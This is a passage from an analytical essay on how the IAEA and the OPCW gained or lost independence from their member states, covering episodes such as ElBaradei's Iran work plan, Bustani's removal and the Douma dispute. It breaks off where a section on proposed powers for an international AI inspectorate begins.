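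Under the state-level concept, the staff consider the country as a whole. They work out the technically plausible ways it could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and choose inspections that cover the most important steps. They might then give more attention to the country with the extraction plant and less to the other.

Inspectors therefore spend less time completing a fixed checklist and more time working with analysts who compare declarations with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. They can use their limited time better and may notice undeclared activity that a perfect audit of declared material would miss. But the inspection plan now depends more on the staff's judgement, and a state that receives extra inspections finds it harder to check whether the reasons are technical.

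The secretariat had developed such plans since about 2000, at first for states with an Additional Protocol, and later proposed to extend the approach to every state with a safeguards agreement. In 2012 Russia objected that the staff were changing the system without the Board's approval. It also feared that they would rely on foreign intelligence and treat states differently for political reasons. Argentina, Brazil and Iran, among others, also raised concerns. The secretariat replied that it was only using powers it already had. The model agreement tells it to consider the features of a state's nuclear industry when deciding how many inspections to carry out.

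The General Conference asked for an explanation. The secretariat's first report, in August 2013, did not settle the matter, so it held further consultations and produced a much longer document a year later. It gave several assurances:

- The concept creates no new rights or obligations, for states or for the agency.
- The agency will not use it to obtain the access or information that only an Additional Protocol provides.
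- Staff will consult each state about the approach to it, especially about inspections on the ground.
- They will rely on a list of objective factors about the state and exclude political considerations.

The Board took note of the document in September 2014 without endorsing the concept or telling the secretariat to stop. The General Conference welcomed the assurances in a resolution that month, and work on the new approaches continued. One of the listed factors, the nature of a state's cooperation with the agency, still seems to leave much to judgement.

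This increase in the agency's powers comes closer to drift than any other. The staff began it and developed it for years before members debated it properly. The objectors came from several regions and included Argentina and Brazil, which had little else in common with Iran, another objector. Russia also objected, but its motives were mixed. It faces few inspections itself because it is a nuclear-weapon state, and the dispute peaked as Russia's relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine. The United States and European governments supported the concept, so it is hard to say whether it served the staff, those governments or both. The secretariat apparently read its mandate generously when it began the change, and its critics then made it define the limits in writing.

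### ElBaradei and Iraq

The agency returned to Iraq in late 2002 under a Security Council resolution, while the United States argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. He reported that documents purporting to show Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that aluminium tubes American officials had linked to centrifuges were probably meant for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

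After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Inspectorates rarely have their findings checked so thoroughly, and the government that had disputed them led this check. ElBaradei had given the Council the honest report it asked for, so his conduct was not slack, although it defied the agency's most important member.

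The US government then opposed ElBaradei's reappointment, arguing that heads of UN organisations should serve no more than two terms. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had searched intercepts of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats for material against him. Other governments would not support the effort. The United States gave way in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. Four months later, he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

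The lead state could not remove the Director General because it had no coalition behind it, much as American votes alone could not stop loans at the development banks. The need for a coalition gives some protection against capture, but less than it seems to, since a less stubborn official might have heeded the warning long before a vote.

### The work plan and the 2011 report

ElBaradei's handling of Iran is harder to defend as simple fact-finding. Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme for nearly two decades, and by 2007 the Security Council was demanding that it stop enriching uranium. In August 2007 the secretariat agreed a work plan with Iran that listed the outstanding questions about its past activities and the order in which Iran would answer them. The plan stated that there were no other remaining issues.

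ElBaradei had not asked the Board to approve these terms. The United States, Britain and France feared that the plan would let Iran close its file piece by piece while it kept enriching uranium. ElBaradei had already said publicly that events had overtaken the demand for suspension, and he spoke openly of wanting to prevent another war. Those are policy aims, and they differed from the Council's decisions.

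In the Director General's defence, settling questions about a state's declarations is part of the secretariat's job, and the plan committed nobody to lift sanctions. Many non-aligned members welcomed it, and the Board did not overturn it. By February 2008 the agency considered most of the listed questions answered or no longer outstanding, except those about documents that described apparent weapons research. Iran called the documents forgeries. The plan is still the clearest case here of a Director General using his discretion for an aim of his own. It counts as slippage if the Board as a whole did not want it, but the governors were too divided to show whether that was so.

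Yukiya Amano of Japan succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. Shortly before taking office, he told US diplomats that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions, including on Iran, according to a US cable that WikiLeaks later released. In November 2011 he published a detailed annex on the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme, which drew on the agency's own work and on information from more than ten member states. The annex concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, that a structured programme had existed until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued.

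Iran called the report American propaganda, and Russia said it contained little new and would harm diplomacy. The Board then voted 32 to 2 to express deep concern about Iran's activities. In December 2015 the agency's final assessment upheld the main conclusion about the period before 2003 but found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The agency also judged that the activities had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills.

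Much of the evidence had reached the secretariat while ElBaradei was in charge. In 2009 he rejected as baseless the claim that he was holding back an internal analysis of it. ElBaradei and Amano thus gave overlapping evidence very different prominence. Both men's reports might pass a sentence-by-sentence check for accuracy, because they differed in what each man chose to publish and when. Brown also lists flexibility in reporting among the features of the agency's conduct after 2002. The cable is good evidence that Amano leaned towards the lead state, but the later assessment suggests that this affected emphasis more than the core finding.

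### Iran since June 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, for a comprehensive report on Iran. He delivered it at the end of May 2025. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

In the days before the war, Grossi repeatedly said he could not be sure Iran's enrichment was entirely peaceful, and Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). After the fighting began, he said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iranian officials replied that this came too late. Iran's UN ambassador later called him "unfit" to lead the UN because he had not condemned the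 strikes, according to Vilches Arguello's *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy* (2025).

The two statements are compatible, because an inspectorate without access may be unable to confirm that a programme is peaceful and also have no proof of a weapon. Grossi did not choose the timing alone, since the Board had commissioned the report and debated it at its regular June meeting. On the record, the Board's majority used its inspectorate as the rules allow. Iran's stronger point is that governments can use an accurate report in ways the Agency cannot control, and that a careful Director General might have stressed the lack of proof earlier.

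Opinions of the agency's impartiality largely depend on which side of the dispute over Iran people take. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) praised the agency's work as professional, independent and impartial. European governments had sponsored the resolution against Iran, so their praise is no better evidence than Iran's complaint.

Inspections recovered briefly after the 2025 war. That November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities that had not been attacked. *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) blamed the attacks for the remaining gaps. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access elsewhere, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges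 Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

Iran argues that nobody can expect routine inspections under continuing aggression, and calls them "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was a legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In a November report, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps.

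The agency has meanwhile lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. Its last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. A government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide such a plant. Inspectors can therefore lose access when a state believes their findings help its enemies choose targets, even if the findings are fair.

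### Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Grossi for Secretary-General in November 2025, and diplomats and commentators soon raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The General Assembly had asked candidates who held posts in the UN system to consider suspending their work during the campaign, and the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council repeated the request in a joint letter. Grossi answered that the wording required him only to consider it. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports that he had considered it and had told the IAEA's Board that the nature of his job meant he must continue.

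The other serving official in the race at the time, Rebeca Grynspan, temporarily stepped aside as head of UNCTAD in March 2026. In PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she said a conflict of interest can exist even when nobody misuses a post, because travel, publicity and access to governments can also help a candidate. Grossi promised to pay his own campaign expenses, but that does not remove the advantage of meeting foreign ministers as part of his job.

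A more serious worry was that Grossi's candidacy could affect the agency's judgement. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, and the agency deals with several of them on dangerous matters. It monitors safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies. A former senior UN official told PassBlue that Russia might tell Grossi to "back off" after an incident there, and that he would have Russia's veto in mind. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a legal researcher, expected him to avoid angering the United States. Jean Krasno, who leads a campaign for a woman Secretary-General, questioned why he had spoken about Iran's compliance shortly before the June 2025 attacks.

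Nobody in these accounts pointed to any finding Grossi had altered, and the former official called the worry about Russia speculative. Sam Daws, who once worked in Kofi Annan's office, described Grossi as a neutral and steady international civil servant. Even so, the incentive resembles the one behind the shading that Malis and colleagues describe, which can happen without instruction from the powerful state.

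Verfassungsblog's *Campaigning From Within* (2026) argues that suspending an agency head who is running for UN Secretary-General is unrealistic and may harm the agency's work. It recommends that such candidates keep their two roles apart, avoid using either to win support for the other, and, if they lose, discuss with the new Secretary-General whether they can stay on. Promises like these would help only if outsiders could tell when a candidate broke them.

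The contest for UN secretary-general was still undecided in early December 2026. In the Security Council's tenth straw poll, seven members encouraged Grossi's candidacy and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged it, according to WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*. The ballots are secret, so they do not show which governments opposed him or why. He had not left his IAEA post, and no organ had required him to.

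### Brown's thesis and the members' consent

Sorted by the four questions, the episodes look quite different from one another.

| Episode | Who began it | Who authorised it | Who objected | Whose aims it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection in North Korea, 1993 | Secretariat, partly on American evidence | The Board, under an existing agreement | North Korea; China and Libya over the referral | Most members' |
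| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Secretariat and members, after Iraq | The Board, then each state that joined | States worried about cost and intrusion | Most members' and the staff's |
| Findings on Iraq, 2003 | Security Council | Security Council | United States | The Council's, as its resolution stated them |
| Work plan with Iran, 2007 | ElBaradei and Iran | No organ beforehand | United States, Britain, France | ElBaradei's, Iran's and some members' |
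| Report on Iran, 2011 | Amano | Part of his reporting duties; the Board acted on it | Iran, Russia | Those of the United States and most of the Board |
| State-level concept, 2012–14 | Secretariat | The Board only took note | Russia, Argentina, Brazil, Iran | The staff's and Western members' |
| Report on Iran, 2025 | The Board | The Board | Iran, Russia, China | The majority's |
| Grossi's candidacy, 2025–26 | Argentina and Grossi | No permission required | Some diplomats and commentators; Iran on other grounds | Grossi's and Argentina's |

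In *Nuclear Authority*, the political scientist Robert Brown (2015) treats such events as part of one long development, in which an agency that states created to help them cooperate acquired power over them. He defines authority as the power to issue rules and commands that others expect they must obey. Brown argues that states repeatedly needed a body whose expertise they could all accept and which stood apart from their quarrels. Each time the agency met that need, delegating to it became more routine. In his account, the agency began as a pawn of the superpowers, became a forum for many states, and by the late 1990s was an authority in its own right.

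His slides trace how the inspectors' aims changed. At first they checked whether declarations were accurate. After Iraq they also checked whether declarations were complete, and later they looked at proliferation more generally. He wondered in 2012 whether research on weapons would come next. No single decision produced the whole change, which is why a member that compared the agency's powers in 1970 with those in 2012 might feel it had lost control.

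On the rival reading, members approved each step and could have refused. This fits the Additional Protocol well, and Hibbs's evidence on safety and security supports it, because members did refuse in those areas. Hibbs also attributes the growth of safeguards to the shocks of Iraq and North Korea, which led states to grant new legal powers. Brown's argument also depends largely on consent. Air University Press' *Nuclear Authority*, a review of his book, summarises the source of the agency's power as persistent demand for its autonomy and states' continued willingness to cede authority.

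None of these episodes clearly tests one reading against the other, because in none of them did a majority of the Board try to take back a power and fail. Most other members wanted ElBaradei to stay when the United States tried to remove him, and Russia never assembled a majority against the state-level concept. As the delegation models predict, the secretariat gained the most freedom when members disagreed about what they wanted, in 2007 and 2012.

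States differ in how much control over the agency they have lost. The agency has real authority over a government under inspection, because an adverse finding can lead to sanctions and the government cannot withdraw the finding by itself. A Board majority has lost far less control, because it still decides the budget and the Director General's appointment. Even a single state can escape the agency's authority if it accepts the consequences, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003.

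## The record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The IAEA's Board prefers consensus, so the agency's records often don't show how many members wanted a change. For two decades the OPCW's members also settled almost everything by consensus, though they voted to remove a Director-General in 2002. Since 2018 they have voted on most serious disputes, and the organisation's reports list how each state voted. This makes it easier to tell whether the staff, one powerful member or a majority was behind a decision.

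### Controls on the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Many of the plants that inspectors visit belong to private companies. To protect those companies' secrets, the governments that negotiated the treaty wrote the inspectors' procedures into the treaty itself, in a Verification Annex of eleven parts. For example, if a plant makes chemicals on the least restrictive of the treaty's three lists, inspectors must give five days' notice and may stay for only 24 hours unless the state agrees to a longer visit.

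Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The inspected state can add comments, and inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. Samples that leave the site go to at least two designated laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to stay designated, according to an OPCW paper reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The Conference elects a 20-member commission to handle disputes over confidentiality, according to OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). These rules protect commercial secrets, but they also keep member states from seeing much of the evidence behind a finding.

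Most OPCW staff may serve no more than seven years. The Director-General may serve at most two four-year terms, whereas the head of the IAEA can stay indefinitely. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

Only member states, not the secretariat, can start a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. A member may request one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

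No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba made accusations about the American base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. But a government that makes a request may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The IAEA's secretariat has not pressed for a special inspection against a state's will since 1993, so such powers seem to go unused whether states or a secretariat hold them.

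### The removal of José Bustani

The first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000 the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term due to end in 2005. By February 2002 the US government was asking him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that its real concern was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was preparing its case for war.

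The United States first put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, according to *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, which meant that slightly fewer than half of the states taking part had voted to remove him.

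Bustani appealed to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision. In 2003 the judges held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. They called the Conference's reasons extremely vague, and wrote that letting members dismiss the head of an organisation at will would expose its officials to pressure and political change. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body.

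The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and another diplomat already held it.

The ruling supports part of Bustani's account. The judges wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States. But they did not rule on his claim that Washington had threatened to withhold its contributions, or test the complaints about his management. One member, the United States, began the episode and benefited from it. The 43 abstentions look more like reluctance to quarrel with Washington than support, though the judgment does not give the abstainers' reasons.

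The judgment also bars the members as a whole from dismissing a Director-General mid-term merely because they have lost confidence in the head, though they can still let a term run out or change the mandate. In practice this protection is weak, because a lead state that wants a Director-General gone would probably accept the organisation paying three years' salary. The protection also ends with the term, so it would not have helped ElBaradei when the United States opposed his reappointment.

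### The Fact-Finding Mission

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the chemical weapons it had declared. The following spring, reports spread that helicopters were dropping cylinders of chlorine on rebel-held villages. The convention provides for investigations of alleged use only when a member requests one, and no member did.

On 29 April 2014, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü announced that he would send a fact-finding mission to Syria. He relied on his general authority to uphold the convention's purpose and on the Syrian government's consent. The mission could determine whether a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, but not who had used it. Later that year, it reported that chlorine had been used systematically and repeatedly in three villages. The Executive Council expressed its support for the mission in February 2015, some nine months after the work began, and the Security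 Council did so in March.

This is the clearest case of staff initiative in the OPCW's history. The treaty's negotiators left the decision to investigate to the member states, and when the members did not use that power, the Director-General found another legal route. It is doubtful that this was slack, however, since the accused state consented, both councils approved, and no member tried to stop the mission at the start. Russia and Syria later attacked its methods, especially its use of witnesses and samples from places it had not visited.

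### The power to attribute attacks

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the Mechanism's renewal in November 2017 (The Trench, *Sanctioning Syria*, 2021).

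Eleven states, including Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Japan, then requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference. More than 64 members approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). It was the first session called at a member's request since 2002, the year Bustani was removed, as a British minister noted (Parallel Parliament, 2018, *Chemical Weapons Convention*).

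On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, as OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) records. The report does not give the number of abstentions, which SIPRI puts at 26 and The Trench at 27. Members had already rejected five amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, none of which won more than 23 votes.

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructs the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the Director-General can help to identify attackers only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for help. The decision also invites the Director-General to propose ways of strengthening the secretariat.

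The decision's legal grounds are mostly general. Article VIII of the convention allows the Conference to make decisions on any matter related to the treaty (paragraph 19) and to promote the treaty's purpose (paragraph 20). The decision also cites a passage in the Verification Annex requiring investigators to report information that might identify a weapon's origin.

Russia argued that assigning blame was a matter for the Security Council and that giving the organisation this power amounted to amending the treaty. Russia could have blocked an amendment alone, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. An ordinary decision on substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and the 24 votes against this one were fewer than the 42 needed to block it.

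Both readings have some support in the treaty's text. The annex mentions the origin of weapons, but in the context of investigations that a member requests, and knowing where a chemical came from does not establish who dropped it. But the treaty also gives the Conference wide authority to decide what implementing it requires, so the new power counts as an authorised change of mandate, made over a minority's objections. The minority that voted against the proposal included India, South Africa and the Philippines as well as Syria's allies, so some of the opposition probably had little to do with protecting Syria.

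Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported that Russia's envoy called the organisation's future into question after the vote. In November, according to Reuters (2018), the members voted 82 to 30 against an attempt to curb the new powers, and faced their first vote on a budget. Budgets now had to pay for the investigators. The 2021 budget passed by 103 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions.

### The suspension of Syria's voting rights

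The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team in June 2019. Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once by dropping a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof. This was the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

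The members then followed the treaty's procedure for violations. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored these weapons, declare any it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this.

On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. It had never used its power to impose sanctions before. It adopted a French draft, supported by 46 delegations, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), relies on Article VIII, paragraph 21(k), and Article XII, paragraph 2. The first allows the Conference to take measures to ensure compliance, and the second allows it to suspend the rights of a state that has missed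 a deadline for correcting a compliance problem. In November 2023 members also restricted chemical transfers to Syria, on a proposal from 48 countries (OPCW 2023).

The Trench found that between the 2018 and 2021 votes, support rose by five states and opposition fell by nine. Botswana and the Philippines moved from opposition to support, and eight states, including India and South Africa, moved from opposition to abstention. The Trench also reports that a majority in every regional group backed the sanctions, which is true only if states that abstained or did not vote are excluded. Of the 56 Asian members, 16 voted in favour, 9 voted against, 16 abstained and the rest did not vote.

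The 2021 decision also gave the secretariat an unusual role. Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the required measures, so the members had made a political decision depend on a technical finding.

### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian forces were besieging. One yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof terrace of an apartment building and another on a bed in a second building. The government was responsible if aircraft had dropped the cylinders, but its opponents had staged the scene if someone had placed them there. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later, before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the town.

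In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas. Two OPCW inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, who had examined the cylinders, wrote an engineering assessment that leaked in May 2019. He thought both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. The second inspector, who had worked on an early draft of the mission's interim report, complained in an internal email in June 2018 that the edited version misrepresented the facts. He said that the samples held only traces of chlorinated compounds, and that the editors had removed doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. A dissenting inspector also told the journalist Jonathan Steele that American officials had met the drafting team and pressed it to blame Syria.

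Director-General Fernando Arias ordered an inquiry into the leak, which found in February 2020 that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. According to the inquiry, Henderson had played a minor supporting role and did not belong to the mission. He disputes this. The second inspector had left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not back their views. The inquiry examined the two men's conduct and did not re-examine the chemistry or the engineering.

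Defenders of the report answer that the mission consulted three outside engineering experts, whose analyses supported its account of the damage. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The team also considered and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. After the Assad government fell, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressured them to deny the attack.

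The report's critics reply that the same secretariat produced both findings, that it has not named the outside engineers, and that it never let the dissenters present their case to independent scientists. Bustani sat on a panel that examined leaked material in 2019 and supported the dissenters. When Russia invited him to address the Security Council in October 2020, Western members forced a vote that kept him from speaking.

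The later evidence favours the official finding, mainly because the second team examined the rival explanation directly and some witnesses who had supported that explanation have withdrawn their accounts. This evidence does not show that the secretariat handled the disagreement well. The treaty allows inspectors to attach differing observations to an ordinary inspection report, but the mission worked outside those procedures, and most governments learned of the dispute from leaks.

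Few outsiders could judge the question from the evidence. A diplomat could read two engineering assessments with opposite conclusions, but could not see all the data behind either. Many governments seem to have trusted whichever experts agreed with their existing view of Syria. The leaks showed members that experts disagreed, but not which experts were right. Members would have learned more from a review team that neither side had chosen and that had access to the original samples and measurements.

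### Syria after Assad, and Russia's position

Rebels overthrew Bashar Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to the inspectors. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such verification for declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

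For years the secretariat had told members that it could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete, and the discoveries support this. As in Iraq after 2003, a change of government allowed an unusually thorough check of the inspectors' work, and they had been right. The bombs do not, however, establish who attacked Douma.

Members also changed their own condition for restoring Syria's rights. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Executive Council to decide the matter "taking into account any progress made", and added that its decision set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Syria no longer had to complete every measure first, and the Director-General's report no longer settled the question. The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus according to DW. Sixty-six states co-sponsored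 the draft (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026).

The announcement came a day after the United States said it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, so the lead state clearly favoured the change. But Qatar proposed it and no Council member opposed it, which makes capture an unlikely explanation. The members changed the rule to match their new aims, and the ease with which they did so suggests that they had not lost control of the secretariat. In July 2025, Arias had reminded them that the secretariat's existing mandates on Syria remained binding (OPCW, 2025).

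Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, succeeded Arias in July 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) by the Russian state agency TASS. The organisation's members still disagree sharply. The 2024 annual Conference closed without adopting a report, according to the OPCW's *Chairperson’s Report of the Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has complained that members increasingly call for votes instead of seeking consensus.

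Russia has lost the most in these votes. In 2023 it received 65 votes for re-election to the Executive Council, one fewer than it needed. It received 51 votes in November 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, objected that states with shared military interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). Substantive decisions need the votes of 28 of the 41 members, so a group that size could block any decision but not pass one alone.

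In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain accuses Russia of killing with nerve agents and of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that the OPCW, at Ukraine's request, has tested samples from the front and confirmed the presence of a toxic substance, and that Ukraine wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. The investigators' standing mandate covers only Syria. A secretariat that wanted more authority would be strongly tempted to stretch that mandate to Ukraine, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the OPCW's secretariat has done so.

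### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no say in the commission's powers, and inspectors could demand to go almost anywhere. Governments lent the commission most of its experts, paid them, and supplied aircraft and intelligence. The commission needed this help because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. By the mid-1990s its teams were intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how officials moved material ahead of inspections.

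In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used this work to collect information for its own purposes. In March the *Post* added that American operatives had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system without its leaders' knowledge. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said the United States had taken over the interception. Richard Butler, the commission's head, denied knowingly letting any member spy through it.

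The inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998, when the inspectors withdrew just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Iraq did not let them back in. A year later the Security Council replaced their commission with a new body that hired its inspectors as UN employees.

UNSCOM is a clear example of capture. One member state used the commission for its own purposes without authorisation from any UN organ, though the inspectors also did the job the Security Council had given them and found much of what Iraq had hidden. Iraq had accused them of spying for years, and the accusation was partly true, although protests from a state under inspection usually prove little.

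The OPCW hires its own inspectors and pays them from a budget that all members fund, which blocks some of the ways a single member could gain influence. Voluntary contributions could still give individual members influence. Britain has given £3.5 million to the OPCW's trust fund for Syria since Assad fell, though that does not show that Britain has steered the work.

### Staff aims, single members and majorities

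| Episode | Who began it | Who authorised it | Who objected | Whose aims it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Bustani, 2002 | United States | The Conference, 48–7; a tribunal later set it aside | Seven members and Bustani | The United States' |
| Fact-Finding Mission, 2014 | Director-General | Syria by consent; both councils in 2015 | Nobody at first; later Russia and Syria | The staff's and most members' |
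| Power to attribute attacks, 2018 | Britain and ten other states | The Conference, 82–24 | Russia, China, India, South Africa and others | The majority's and the staff's |
| Suspension of Syria, 2021 | France and its co-sponsors | The Conference, 87–15 | Syria, Russia, China, Iran and others | The majority's |
| Return of Syria's rights, 2026 | Qatar | The Council, by consensus | Nobody on record | Syria's and the members' |
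| Intelligence use of UNSCOM, 1990s | United States | No organ | Iraq, Russia and others | The United States' |

Only the Fact-Finding Mission began as the staff's own project, and the members adopted it within a year. Bustani's removal and the spying in Iraq were the work of one member, which fits Urpelainen's and Kleine's accounts of influence by single states. In 2018 and 2021, a majority overruled a minority. The dispute over Douma does not fit the table because people disagree about whether the staff reported honestly. If the dissenters were right, the episode was slippage or capture.

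Russia describes the votes of 2018 and 2021 as a Western takeover, which would mean that a group of members had captured the organisation. The regional figures in The Trench allow a rough test of this claim. In 2018 the Western and Eastern European groups supplied 46 of the 82 votes in favour. With 24 votes against, those 46 alone would have fallen just short of two-thirds, so the proposal needed support from Africa, Asia or Latin America, where 36 states voted for it. In 2021 the same two groups again supplied 46 votes, which would have been enough on their own because only 15 states voted against. Russia's description therefore fits the 2018 vote, which created the new power, less well than the 2021 vote.

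The treaty's controls on inspectors had little effect on the outcome of any of these episodes. Seven-year contracts and secrecy agreements did not protect Bustani from a member that could call a special session, or stop Üzümcü from starting an investigation that no state had requested. The voting rule mattered more. The OPCW's secretariat gained its largest new power because two-thirds of the members voting could overrule the rest, whereas the IAEA's secretariat had the most freedom when its members could not agree.

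## The powers proposed for an international AI body

No international body inspects AI companies the way the OPCW inspects chemical plants. The bodies that exist in December 2026 write reports, compare test methods or bring officials together. Governments have discussed an inspectorate only in general terms, and the more detailed plans come from researchers.

### What exists in December 2026

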